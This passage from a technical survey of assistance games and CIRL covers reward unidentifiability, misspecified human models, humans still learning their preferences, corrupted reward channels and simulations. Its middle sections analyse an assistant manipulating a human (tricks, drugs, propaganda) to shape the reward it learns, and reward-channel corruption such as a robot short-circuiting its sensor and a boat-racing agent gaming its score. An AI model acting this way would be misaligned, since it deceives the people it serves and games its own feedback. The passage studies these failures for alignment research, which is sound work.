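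### Telling goals from mistakes

So far the assistant has known how often the human errs, but it may have to learn this from her behaviour too. In the office game, someone who prefers staples and slips 10 per cent of the time makes staples in nine demonstrations out of ten. So does someone who prefers paperclips and slips 90 per cent of the time. The assistant can't tell these two people apart, however many demonstrations it sees.

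Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all her biases and limitations. The assistant knows her policy π perfectly and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it is given. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

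Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function that fits the human's behavior makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. To see why, take the reward function R with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, which earn M and m. Both R and −R fit what the human did. If the assistant's policy earns v under R, its regret is M − v under R and v − m under −R. These add up to M − m, the largest possible regret, so one of them must be at least half of that.

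The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to generate π, and three absurd pairs contain little else:

- She wants nothing, and her planner always produces π.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the highest immediate reward.
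- She gets −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the lowest immediate reward.

An assistant that accepted the second explanation would help her repeat all her mistakes. A realistic explanation, with real goals and a list of human biases, takes a longer program. Even if the assistant found it, reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward would give another explanation with the opposite goals and about the same length.

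The simplicity results are less rigorous than the first theorem. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition, and call the results semi-formal.

One reply is that human biases are sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited computing power, which would narrow down the possible planners. They answer that this seems extremely difficult to apply in practice, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution. Another reply is that the human can tell the assistant what she wants. But speaking is also behaviour, and to learn from what she says, the assistant has to assume that her statements usually reflect her goals.

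Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises "normative assumptions" and conclude that designers must build some in. They also note that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so humans must already share such assumptions. The result does not show that designers need many of them. In the office game, assuming that ε is below 1/2 is enough. That would be a poor assumption about a smoker who wants to quit, or anyone else who makes the same mistake most of the time.

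### When the error model is slightly wrong

Any assumptions designers build in will be somewhat inaccurate. For example, if the assistant expects independent slips at a rate of 10 per cent, and a person who prefers paperclips makes staples four times out of habit, the assistant's odds that the person prefers staples rise to more than 6,500 to 1.

Some inaccuracies do no harm. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider a learner that assumes behaviour follows from rewards by a rule f when the true rule is g. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward function. They call f robust to this error if R_H is always equivalent to R*. Equivalent can mean that the two have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

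Provided that f would find an equivalent reward function if it were correct, they prove that it is robust exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R,

where t changes reward functions only into equivalent ones. In other words, the real human must behave exactly as the assumed human would with an equivalent reward function. A wrong β passes this test. A person with twice the assumed β behaves like a person with the assumed β and doubled rewards, and doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

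This guarantee holds for the environment in which the human acted, but an assistant usually has to act elsewhere. Suppose a person with θ = 0.4 and β = 1 makes office supplies many times, considering only her own items. The assistant assumes β = 2. It learns from the frequencies of her choices that β(1 − 2θ) = 0.2, so it infers that θ = 0.45. This estimate ranks her three options correctly because each contains two items. The assistant's own options contain 90 or 100 items, so a small error in the value of an item can change which one looks best. Here, the assistant values 90 staples at 49.5, just under the 50 for the mixed batch, but they are worth 54 to her.

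Other inaccuracies in the assumed model of behaviour do more damage. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate ask how far behaviour can depart from that model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given threshold. They conclude that very mild departures can cause very large errors.

The Boltzmann formula, for example, converts ratios of probabilities into differences in value. An option that a person takes once in a thousand times and one that she takes once in a million therefore differ in value by ln(1,000)/β, or 6.9 at β = 1. Yet the two frequencies differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If something other than value causes a few of her rare actions, the assistant can badly misjudge how much she dislikes them.

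### Can the assistant steer what it learns?

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* that a wrong model of the human can also give the assistant a reason to manipulate her. He criticizes CIRL's assumption that she knows her own values and is either perfectly rational or noisily rational in a specific way.

In his example, the assistant can begin with a manipulative act, such as a trick, a drug or propaganda. The human will pursue one goal if it does and another if it doesn't. The assistant can predict this but doesn't know which goal is really hers. If it treats whatever she pursues as her true reward, it can in effect choose that reward with its first move, and it will choose the one that is easier to satisfy.

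The office game can test this argument. Suppose the assistant can make 120 paperclips at a time instead of 90, and has a trick that causes anyone to make two paperclips. The human is otherwise an error-free expert. Without the trick, the expected total reward is 80.25. If the assistant uses the trick and then treats her paperclips as a sincere demonstration, it expects 120 × 3/4 + 1.5 = 91.5, so it tricks her. The true expected total is 61, because her θ is still uniform on [0, 1].

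This assistant's reasoning is inconsistent, however. It was certain that a tricked human would make paperclips, so seeing the paperclips should not change its belief. If it applies Bayes' rule with the same model it uses for prediction, the trick is worth 61 and it leaves her alone. For any assistant that does this, the average of its possible future beliefs equals its present belief, so it cannot expect to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction. Human error alone therefore does not produce the incentive Armstrong describes. That incentive could arise in a system that predicts people with one model and interprets them with another, for example by combining an accurate learned predictor with a fixed Boltzmann formula.

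Armstrong also considers a consistent assistant that believes she has a compound goal, such as "paperclips if tricked, staples otherwise". This assistant only updates its beliefs, but it still tricks her if tricked people are easier to please. This is the same problem as with Bob's assistant, where influence changes whose wishes count. She has no such compound goal, so the assistant would be wrong about her, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that her behaviour cannot prove it wrong.

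One reader replied that CIRL may be unable to represent manipulation, because the human's state of mind is not part of the world state that both players see. Adding a hidden mental state would fix this, but the designer would still have to specify which mental states make the human's actions misleading. Another reader thought these failings were minor, since an AI can hardly be expected to work out what a confused person wants. Armstrong answered that he considers the problem fundamental.

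An assistant can influence the evidence it learns from without manipulating it. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study an assistant that commits to a policy before each episode, after which the human responds. In their main illustration, the assistant unlocks doors in a maze, and the human walks to a target that only she knows. Her route depends on both her target and which doors are open, so the assistant can test different guesses about the target by changing the layout. Kleine Büning and colleagues show that the assistant can learn the reward efficiently when its policies have a large effect on how the environment responds to the human.

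## Theory: people who do not know their own reward, and corrupted signals

People often find out what they like by trying it. In the previous section's models, the human knew θ from the start, though she could make mistakes in acting on it. If she has to learn θ from experience, her early choices are partly guesses, and an assistant that treats them as settled preferences will infer the wrong θ.

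*Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017) changes the 2016 game so that neither player sees θ. After each step, the human observes the reward that the two actions earned, while the assistant observes only her action. θ is still fixed, so her behaviour changes because she is learning rather than because her tastes are changing. CIRL is the special case in which she can infer θ exactly from the first reward she observes.

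### Tea or coffee

In an example from Chan, the human wants one drink each morning and prefers either tea or coffee, with equal probability. The drink she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. The assistant can make tea, make coffee or leave the choice to her, and making a drink herself lowers her reward by 0.1.

If she knew her preference, the assistant should wait one day, see what she makes, and then make the same drink every day. If she doesn't know it, her first choice is a coin toss. An assistant that copies it will give her the wrong drink every day in half of all games, for an average of 0.5 a day. She would do better alone, because a single drink teaches her which one she prefers, and she would then earn 0.9 a day. The best plan is for the assistant to make either drink on the first day, let her make her own on the second, and copy that choice from the third day on. Over 15 days, the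 expected totals are:

| What the assistant does | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Copies her first choice every day | 7.4 |
| Never makes a drink | 13.0 |
| Makes one drink, watches her make one, then copies her | 14.4 |

Making the first drink for her gains only the 0.1 she would have lost by making it herself. The rest of the gain over copying her first choice comes from waiting until her choice reflects something she has learned.

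An assistant can also help by getting her to try things. Suppose making a drink now takes no effort. She starts with an estimate of −1 for each drink, always picks the drink with the higher estimate, and updates only the estimate for the drink she had. Whatever she tries first turns out better than she expected, so she never tries the other one, and half the time she is stuck with the drink worth 0. If the assistant makes each drink once, she learns which is better and her average reward approaches 1 a day.

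### Beliefs about what the human has learned

The 2016 proof relied on θ being the only private information. Here, the human privately observes a reward at every step, so the assistant needs a belief about her current beliefs as well as about θ. Chan points out that the original reduction to a single-actor POMDP therefore fails. The general problem is a Dec-POMDP, as it was when neither player could see the whole world.

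The problem becomes more manageable if her memory is limited to a fixed set of states, Φ. Chan proves that a coordinator can then treat her memory as part of the hidden state, which gives |S|·|Θ|·|Φ| combinations. The coordinator specifies what she should do and remember for each memory state and each reward she might just have observed. In the tea-or-coffee game, three memory states are enough (undecided, prefers tea, prefers coffee), which gives 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 hidden states. A person who remembered everything would need a separate memory state for every possible history.

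A simpler version takes the human's way of learning as given. The assistant then chooses only its own actions, so it faces an ordinary POMDP. Chan considers this more realistic than assuming that the human coordinates optimally with an optimal machine, but it requires the assistant to know how the human learns.

### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study when this kind of help can succeed. A multi-armed bandit is a set of N options, called arms, each with its own unknown average payoff. A player who always picks the arm that has done best so far may miss a better one, while a player who explores too much wastes rounds on bad arms. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

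1. The human suggests an arm, based on the arms and payoffs she has seen.
2. The assistant sees her suggestion and pulls either that arm or another one.
3. The human sees which arm the assistant pulled and what it paid.

The assistant never sees a payoff. Regret in a round is the gap between the best arm's average payoff and that of the arm the assistant pulled. The pair is *consistent* if the average regret per round goes to zero.

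If the human already knows the arms and only makes random slips, the assistant can pull whichever arm she has suggested most often. Suppose there are two arms whose average payoffs differ by 0.2, and she suggests the better one 80 per cent of the time. Chan and colleagues prove a bound that limits the expected total regret in this case to at most 1, however long the game lasts. A player who has to learn the arms from their payoffs cannot guarantee such a limit, because in some cases that player's regret must keep growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

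Helping a learner is harder, but Chan and colleagues prove that some assistant can make the pair consistent if the learner suggests the arm with the highest average payoff to date more often than any other arm. The assistant reserves some rounds for pulling each arm in turn, and otherwise pulls the arm she has suggested most often. The reserved rounds never stop, but they become rarer. If they fall on the square numbers, for example, they make up 1 per cent of the first 10,000 rounds and 0.1 per cent of the first million. These rounds eventually make her averages accurate for every arm, so the best arm becomes her most common suggestion.

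Without the reserved rounds, the same learner can lead the assistant to a permanent mistake. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, which she knows, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. She tries the unknown arm first and gets 0. Its average is now 0, so she suggests the safe arm from then on. An assistant that follows her most common suggestion, with ties going to the latest one, also pulls the safe arm, so neither of them tries the unknown arm again. This happens in one game in five, and the pair then loses 0.3 per round on average, forever. If the assistant assumes that she knows what she wants and occasionally slips, each further suggestion of the safe arm makes it more confident that the safe arm is better. Chan and colleagues use a game of this kind to prove that following a learner's most common suggestion can be inconsistent.

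They also prove a necessary condition, which concerns how much her suggestions reveal. If each arm is equally likely to be the best at the start, and the assistant picks a wrong arm with probability at most f, then her suggestions up to that point must carry at least

(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best. With 1,024 arms and f = 0.1, this is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 bits. With two arms, the bound is never above zero, so it rules nothing out. She can pass on only what she has observed, so the assistant also has to make sure that she sees enough of every arm. The paper does not offer a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

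### Why a better learner can be harder to help

Suppose every payoff is either 1 or 0. A person who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" suggests the same arm again after a 1 and a different arm after a 0. On her own she does badly, because she leaves the best arm whenever it fails to pay. With two arms that pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, she plays the better arm only 80 per cent of the time, however long she plays, and earns an average of 0.06 less per round than if she always played it.

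An assistant that knows her rule can work out every payoff from her suggestions. If she suggests the arm that the assistant has just pulled, the payoff must have been 1, and if she suggests another arm, it must have been 0. The assistant can then follow the best possible bandit strategy, using her suggestions only as evidence of the payoffs. Chan and colleagues prove that, with this strategy, the pair's regret equals the lowest that a player who saw the payoffs directly could achieve.

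A more careful learner may reveal less about her payoffs. Suppose she has tried each of two arms 100 times, with average payoffs of 0.7 and 0.4. She will suggest the first arm next whether the latest payoff was 1 or 0, so the assistant can't learn anything about that payoff from her suggestion. Some good learning strategies also choose partly at random, which makes the payoffs even harder to infer. To do well alone, she has to condense all her evidence into one sensible choice, but the assistant would benefit from seeing the evidence itself. This limits how much the assistant can improve on her choices, but it need not make her worse off, because an assistant that copies her suggestions always does as well as she would alone.

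The advantage of win-stay, lose-shift depends on the assistant being able to overrule her choices. If they took effect directly, reporting a 0 would also mean leaving an arm that might be the best. The assistant must also know which rule she follows. Simulations have tested what happens when it assumes the wrong one.

### Random noise and systematic error

The bandit's payoffs are noisy but correct on average, so a person who tries an arm often enough learns its value. A systematic error pushes her observations in the same direction every time, so averaging does not remove it.

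Suppose coffee is really worth 0.6 to someone and tea 0.5. Each cup gives her a good or a bad experience, which she records as 1 or 0, and she then picks the drink with the higher average. If her only problem is random noise, her records have the correct averages of 0.6 and 0.5. Now suppose that the sugar in her tea also makes it seem better than it is, so that its records average 0.7. Her approximate chance of picking tea, the wrong drink, is:

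| Cups of each drink | Random noise only | Tea overrated by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 68% |
| 100 | 8% | 93% |
| 1,000 | below 0.001% | above 99.999% |

More experience corrects her random errors, but it makes her more certain of the wrong answer when the error is systematic. An assistant that sees only her choices will adopt the same mistake. If the assistant knew that she overrated tea by 0.2, it could allow for that, so the dangerous errors are the systematic ones that nobody has identified. If the assistant has the right formula for the Boltzmann errors of the previous section, it can allow for those too, so they are harmless in the long run.

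### When the observed reward is not the true one

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study systematic errors in a decision problem with one agent. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)),

where the corruption function C_s can change the reward differently in each state. The agent's performance depends on the true reward. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading. C_s is then 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward. Another example comes from a boat-racing game in which a trained agent earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

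If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, no agent can do well in the worst case. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret that any policy can have. The proof reverses the reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann's does. For any true reward R, there is a second world in which the true reward is 1 − R and a different corruption function produces the same observations, so a policy that earns more reward in one world earns less in the other. The robot's high reading in the shower might be false, but its reading when it bakes a cake might be false too.

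Limiting the corruption does not always help. Everitt and colleagues construct a family of problems in which at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Their Bayesian agent treats observed rewards only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward, and they describe CIRL as one approach to building such an agent. After exploring, it settles in the state whose observed reward it considers the best evidence of a high true reward, but this state may be corrupt. With 100 states, the agent can lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step. This is a worst case, and if the agent's prior is correct, no other policy does better on average. However, the agent cannot find out by exploring that it is in the worst case.

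### Learning about one place from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so if the reading is inflated, the agent never gets evidence that contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, in which an agent in state s can observe a reward reading for a different state s′. Whether that reading is corrupt depends on s, the state the agent is in when it receives the reading.

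Suppose the household robot has two states, kitchen and shower, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. It knows that at most one of them corrupts its readings. With ordinary feedback, it reads 0 for the kitchen while in the kitchen and 1 for the shower while in the shower. Three possibilities remain:

| True rewards (kitchen, shower) | Explanation |
|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Both readings are correct |
| (0, 0) | The shower reading is wrong |
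| (1, 1) | The kitchen reading is wrong |

Only (1, 0) is impossible, because it would require both readings to be wrong. Repeat visits give the robot no new information, because the readings never change.

With decoupled feedback, the robot gets readings for both states from each location, perhaps by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower. If it reads (0, 1) in both places, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other rewards would mean that both places were corrupt, and at most one is.

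Two viewpoints are not always enough. If the robot reads (1, 0) in the kitchen and (0, 1) in the shower, one of the two places must be corrupt, but it cannot tell which. With a third viewpoint, it could decide by majority vote. Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most q states are corrupt and the agent can reach every state, it can learn the whole true reward function provided it can observe each state's reward either from more than 2q states or from at least one state known to be safe. Its average regret per step then goes to zero.

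The theorem guarantees learning in a finite expected time, but the bound can be very large. With ten states, four actions and an average of at most five steps between any two states, it is about 21 billion steps. The proof uses an agent that moves at random, so one that explores more deliberately could learn much faster.

Decoupled feedback works only if corruption is limited. If every state could be corrupt, every viewpoint might give the same false answer. The theorem therefore suits a sensor that fails in a few places much better than a person whose judgement has the same bias everywhere.

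When the agent can't get decoupled feedback, Everitt and colleagues suggest that it choose at random among the states with high readings instead of always going to the highest. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt, and true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 32 states have readings above 0.968, so an agent choosing among them at random picks the corrupt one about 3 per cent of the time. Under their assumptions, the regret is at most about 0.06 per step. This result depends on good states being much more common than corrupt ones.

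### Where CIRL stands

A CIRL assistant observes no reward, so Everitt and colleagues apply the idea of corruption to its evidence about the reward. The assistant might systematically misread the human's action in certain states, or the human might systematically choose badly in certain situations. Optimal play in the 2016 CIRL game rules out both errors. Everitt and colleagues count both as corruption, although only the first fits the assumptions of the theorem about decoupled feedback.

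Everitt and colleagues classify CIRL as partly decoupled. When the human chooses one action over another, the assistant learns about the states those actions lead to as well as the one she is in. But it sees her act only in the current state, so it can learn about each state from only a few nearby ones, often too few for a reliable majority vote. Everitt and colleagues conclude that CIRL is better protected than ordinary reinforcement learning but unlikely to solve the problem completely. They think stories and careful human evaluation could solve it under reasonably realistic assumptions, because stories can describe any situation from anywhere and an agent could receive careful evaluation in a laboratory where its sensors are reliable. They recommend combining several sources of evidence, as children do when they learn from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents'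 judgements.

One of their examples shows how a CIRL assistant can fail. In a version with a hall and a kitchen, a robot can go to either room by itself or let the human direct it, but her directions have an effect only in the hall. Whenever it lets her direct it there, it observes her telling it to stay, yet half the time it ends up in the kitchen. There are two explanations:

- She wants it in the hall, and her instruction to stay works half the time.
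- She wants it in the kitchen, and her instruction to go there works half the time, but the robot's sensor in the hall misreads the instruction.

Both explanations predict the same observations, so if the robot starts out 90 per cent sure that its sensor works, it will still be 90 per cent sure after a million attempts. It will stay in the hall, which is the worst thing it could do if the sensor is faulty.

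Everitt and colleagues describe a disagreement among AI safety researchers about whether CIRL assistants are vulnerable in this way. Some argued that such an assistant has no incentive to corrupt its own evidence, and others that it depends on a signal as other agents do. The robot in this example has an incentive to get accurate evidence and still reaches the wrong answer, so the incentive is not sufficient. But the example needed two rooms, unreliable instructions and a sensor that fails in the only place where the human can communicate. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an example is much harder to construct for CIRL than for ordinary reinforcement learning, which suggests that CIRL may be less vulnerable.

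### Whether there is an exact reward to learn

In the models above, θ is exact, even when the human has to discover it or the assistant receives false evidence about it. Armstrong argues that a person may have only partial models, each of which gives her clear preferences in familiar situations, and that a complete reward function then exists only once some process has combined them.

Whether an assistant assumes that people know their own reward affects when it should stop asking questions. Suppose it asks the human what she wants, she says "money", and she confirms this when it asks if she is sure. An assistant that assumes she knows her reward has no reason to ask again and starts maximising her money. One that regards her answer as a simplification would ask about unusual cases, such as having plenty of money but nothing to buy and no friends. Armstrong accepts that assuming a known reward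 is harmless in many circumstances and expects disasters only when an assistant takes the assumption to extremes. An assistant that assumes an exact θ could also ask these questions if it modelled people as giving short and careless answers. But it would expect her answers to converge on θ eventually, and they may not if her preferences are still incomplete.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the stronger claim that no utility function can fully represent human values. A utility function ranks all outcomes on one scale, but the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Spizzirri applies this argument to assistance games because they assume that the human has a utility function. The argument depends on Berlin's view, which observations of behaviour can't easily confirm. Spizzirri also accepts that a fixed specification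 is often adequate for a tool with a limited task and outside monitoring.

### Preferences with gaps

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose giving the human several utility functions instead of one. She prefers one option to another if it is better by all of them. If each option is better by a different utility function, she may find the two incomparable. The training data for language models usually cannot record this, because raters have to pick one of two answers.

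A forced choice can make a rational person look careless. Suppose a new job is better than her current one by 3 points for pay and worse by 2 points for free time. When she has to choose, she gives pay a weight w and free time a weight 1 − w, and w varies a little from one occasion to the next. She picks the new job if

3w − 2(1 − w) > 0, or w > 0.4.

If w is roughly normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks the new job about 84 per cent of the time. An assistant that assumes a single utility function would treat the other 16 per cent as mistakes. If the new job were better by 3 points for pay and 2 for free time, she would always choose it, because no weighting would favour the old job.

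An assistant that mistakes these reversals for errors may not defer to the human. As in the off-switch game, if it is certain of her utility and thinks she makes mistakes, it has no reason to let her decide. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she can call options incomparable and is otherwise rational, deferring is never *dominated*, meaning that no other action is better by her standards. They conclude that current alignment methods are flawed from the start because they force raters to choose.

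That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. In their proof, forced choices cause a problem when the assistant is certain of her utility, and an assistant that remained uncertain might still defer. Allowing incomparability doesn't guarantee deference either. If the assistant defers on the job offer, she keeps her current job, because the new one is not better in both respects. If it accepts the offer for her, she gains 3 points for pay and loses 2 for free time. Neither result dominates the other, so the theory permits both. Spizzirri similarly argues that any method that keeps several objectives needs a weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision to choose an action.

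### A single reward as an approximation

A defender of assistance games can reply that, since any action implies some trade-off, the assistant might as well learn the one the human usually makes. The formula of Benavoli and colleagues supports this reply, because her forced choices look like those of a person with a single utility function, with average weights on pay and free time, plus noise. With equal weights, the new job is better by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and an assistant that accepted it would agree with her 84 per cent of the time. If her weights vary at random around a stable average, enough choices will reveal that average. But if the questions always mention pay first and this raises its weight, the error is systematic, and asking more of them will not remove it.

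The approximation is also less reliable for extreme options. Suppose the assistant finds a job that is 100 points better for pay and 90 points worse for free time. The averaged utility function scores it 5 points above her current job, ten times the margin of the first offer. But she would accept it only about 60 per cent of the time, because her weight on pay must be above 90/190, or about 0.47. An assistant that searches widely for the highest score will tend to find such options, while one that chooses among a few ordinary jobs may never encounter them.

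The pattern of a person's reversals is one kind of evidence that could help decide whether a single reward is good enough. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish real incomparability from a limit on how finely a person can tell two values apart. If she has a single utility function and trouble with close calls, her reversals should depend only on how close the options are overall. If she has competing utility functions, her reversals should also depend on how sharply those functions disagree. For example, a job that is better by half a point on both pay and free time has the same average advantage as a job that is better by 3 points on one and worse by 2 on the other. She should reverse herself equally often on both jobs if she has a single utility function, but only on the second job if she has competing ones.

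The other is whether her answers to unfamiliar questions converge. An assistant could put the same hypothetical cases to her in different orders, on different days, and compare the reward functions it infers. If they agree, a single θ is a reasonable model even if she had never considered those cases before. If they depend on the order of the questions, the assistant is helping to construct her reward by asking. A single function might still be adequate for booking a meeting room, where every plausible version leads to the same choice, but not for choosing her career.

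## Simulations with programmed humans

Researchers can test an assistance game without recruiting anyone by writing a program that plays the human. The program needs a rule for choosing actions, such as the Boltzmann formula, and the assistant needs an assumption about that rule. In many of the experiments below, the assistant interprets the simulated human's actions with the same formula that generates them. In others, the experimenters deliberately give the assistant the wrong formula.

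Simulations can show whether an effect that a theorem predicts appears in a particular game, and how large it is there. They also let experimenters vary one thing at a time, for example by raising the human's error rate while her preferences stay the same, which nobody can do with a real person. They cannot show that people behave like the program. A test in which the assistant has the correct formula for the programmed human's behavior reveals especially little about this, because the programmed human follows that formula even if real people don't, so the mismatch does not affect the results. Giving the assistant a wrong formula is more informative, but it tests only the errors that the experimenters thought of.

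### Solving larger games

In Malik and colleagues' cooking game, the human and the assistant each prepare one ingredient, or nothing, at every step. They get a reward of 1 if they make the recipe that the human wants. The scaling tests keep all three assumptions. The human knows her recipe, sees everything and makes no mistakes, and the tests measure only how much computation it takes to find a good pair of policies.

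Malik and colleagues could solve only small versions of the game exactly, so they also added their shortcut to two approximate planners. The first, PBVI, calculates values for only a sample of beliefs. Given an hour, the standard version reached the highest possible value, 0.9025, with three or four ingredients, but scored 0 with five. With the shortcut, it still reached 0.9025 with seven. The second planner, POMCP, estimates values by simulating many ways the game could continue. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, it averaged 0.43 without the shortcut and 0.63 with it, while a competing planner designed for teams averaged 0.51. These averages varied widely between runs, but the shortcut's advantage grew with the number of ingredients. The largest game they solved had about 10 billion states.

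Later work has gone further than these 2018 results. *AssistanceZero* trains assistants for much larger games. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning algorithms that run in polynomial time, but only for repeated one-round games. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) consider planning with the 2018 shortcut still too slow for an assistant that has to respond while someone waits. They identify a class of games in which the assistant can work out the goal from a single action, without needing to plan over future beliefs.

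### Reading a goal from one action

Their example is a building task with two possible target shapes. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The human adds a block, then the assistant adds one. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the human wants the first shape. If she ignores the assistant when choosing, she will certainly place a side block if she wants the first shape, and will do so half the time if she wants the second. An assistant that assumes this, on seeing a side block, raises its belief in the first shape to

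0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) ≈ 0.33.

The assistant still considers the second shape more likely, so it puts a block on top. If she starts with a top block instead, the assistant adds one at the side, which also completes the second shape. A person who wants the first shape therefore cannot get it, whatever she does. For a general prior b, the belief in the first shape after a side block is at most 2b/(1 + b), which is below 1/2 whenever b is below 1/3, so the same problem occurs for any such prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an "inference ceiling".

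Their method overcomes the ceiling by building a short chain of imagined players:

1. A human who ignores the assistant.
2. A naive assistant that learns from that human and sometimes responds at random.
3. A human who plans around the naive assistant.
4. The actual assistant, which interprets its user as the human in step 3.

In the example, suppose the naive assistant is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. A planning human who wants the second shape then expects a reward of 1.76 if she starts with a top block and 1.32 if she starts with a side block, because the naive assistant can infer the shape with certainty from a top block. If she wants the first shape, she expects 0.68 from a side block and −0.24 from a top block. She therefore starts with a top block for the second shape and a side block for the first, so the actual assistant can infer her goal from her first move, and the pair earns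 the full reward of 2 for either shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this procedure finds an optimal policy pair if every goal has its own signal and sending it loses no reward. The running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side. The office-supplies game meets neither condition, because many values of θ share the same three signals and the human gives up a little reward when she makes one of each to teach the assistant.

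The method keeps all three original assumptions: the goal is fixed, both players see the blocks, and the human knows her goal and, in the solution, makes no mistakes. In numerical tests, however, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let her make Boltzmann errors. By their formulas, the assistant's belief in the first shape rises after a side block from 0.20 to about 0.31 when her β is 1, 0.71 when it is 5 and 0.95 when it is 10.

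The human in these tests is always the one the assistant expects. The example is small enough to work out what happens otherwise. The table gives the expected reward with the same prior and a human who makes no errors:

| Assistant's assumption | Human plans around the assistant | Human ignores the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| She plans around it | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| She ignores it | 1.6 | 1.6 |

An assistant that expects the person to teach gains 0.4 if she does and loses 0.4 if she does not, because someone who wants the second shape may place a side block without meaning it as a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this kind of concern by arguing that their assistant responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result. That is true here, since a person can get either shape by starting with the right block, but she has to know which block that is.

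### How much depends on the human's teaching

Malik and colleagues tested the same kind of mismatch in their cooking game. They first compared two pairs in which each player correctly assumed how the other would behave. In the first pair, both players followed the optimal CIRL solution and always prepared the right recipe. In the second, the human cooked as if she were alone and the assistant learned by watching, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and the pair failed up to half the time.

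In one example, a sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, while tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The assistant starts with meat. A human who acts as if she were alone chooses her first ingredient at random, from meat and bread if she wants a sandwich and from all three ingredients if she wants soup. If she makes bread and both recipes were equally likely beforehand, the assistant can be only 60 per cent sure that she wants a sandwich. In the CIRL solution, she makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were alone, but here the assistant can infer from it which recipe she wants.

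They then paired each of four programmed humans with each of four assistants, using three ingredients and four recipes. The table shows how often the pair prepared the right recipe:

| Actual human | Assistant expects an error-free teacher | Expects a teacher with Boltzmann errors | Expects an error-free human acting alone | Expects a human acting alone with Boltzmann errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
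| Teaches, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, Boltzmann errors | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Acts alone, no errors | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Acts alone, Boltzmann errors | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The human's behaviour made much more difference than the assistant's assumption about it. With an error-free teacher, an assistant that expected neither teaching nor errors did as well as one that expected teaching. When the human acted alone, expecting a teacher did no clear harm, though it did in the block-building example, so the harm from this mismatch depends on the game. The pattern was similar in a larger test that added humans who erred at a constant rate and humans with a fixed preference for doing nothing.

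Malik and colleagues conclude that teaching makes the pair more robust to human error. This holds for their programs, but the teaching program has a large advantage over a person because it gets its lessons from the solver. Even when it makes mistakes, it is deviating from a plan that accounts for the assistant's response to every action. None of the four programs represents a person who tries to teach but misjudges how the assistant will respond.

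### Humans who are still learning

Chan and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the human knows her reward. Their simulated bandit has four arms and lasts 50 rounds. Each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the computer draws these probabilities at random before each game. As before, only the human sees the payoffs, and the assistant can overrule her suggestions. They programmed her with five learning rules:

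- *ε-greedy*: she suggests the arm with the best record 90 per cent of the time and a random arm otherwise.
- *Win-stay, lose-shift*: she leaves an arm as soon as it fails to pay, as in the previous section.
- *Thompson sampling*: she suggests each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.
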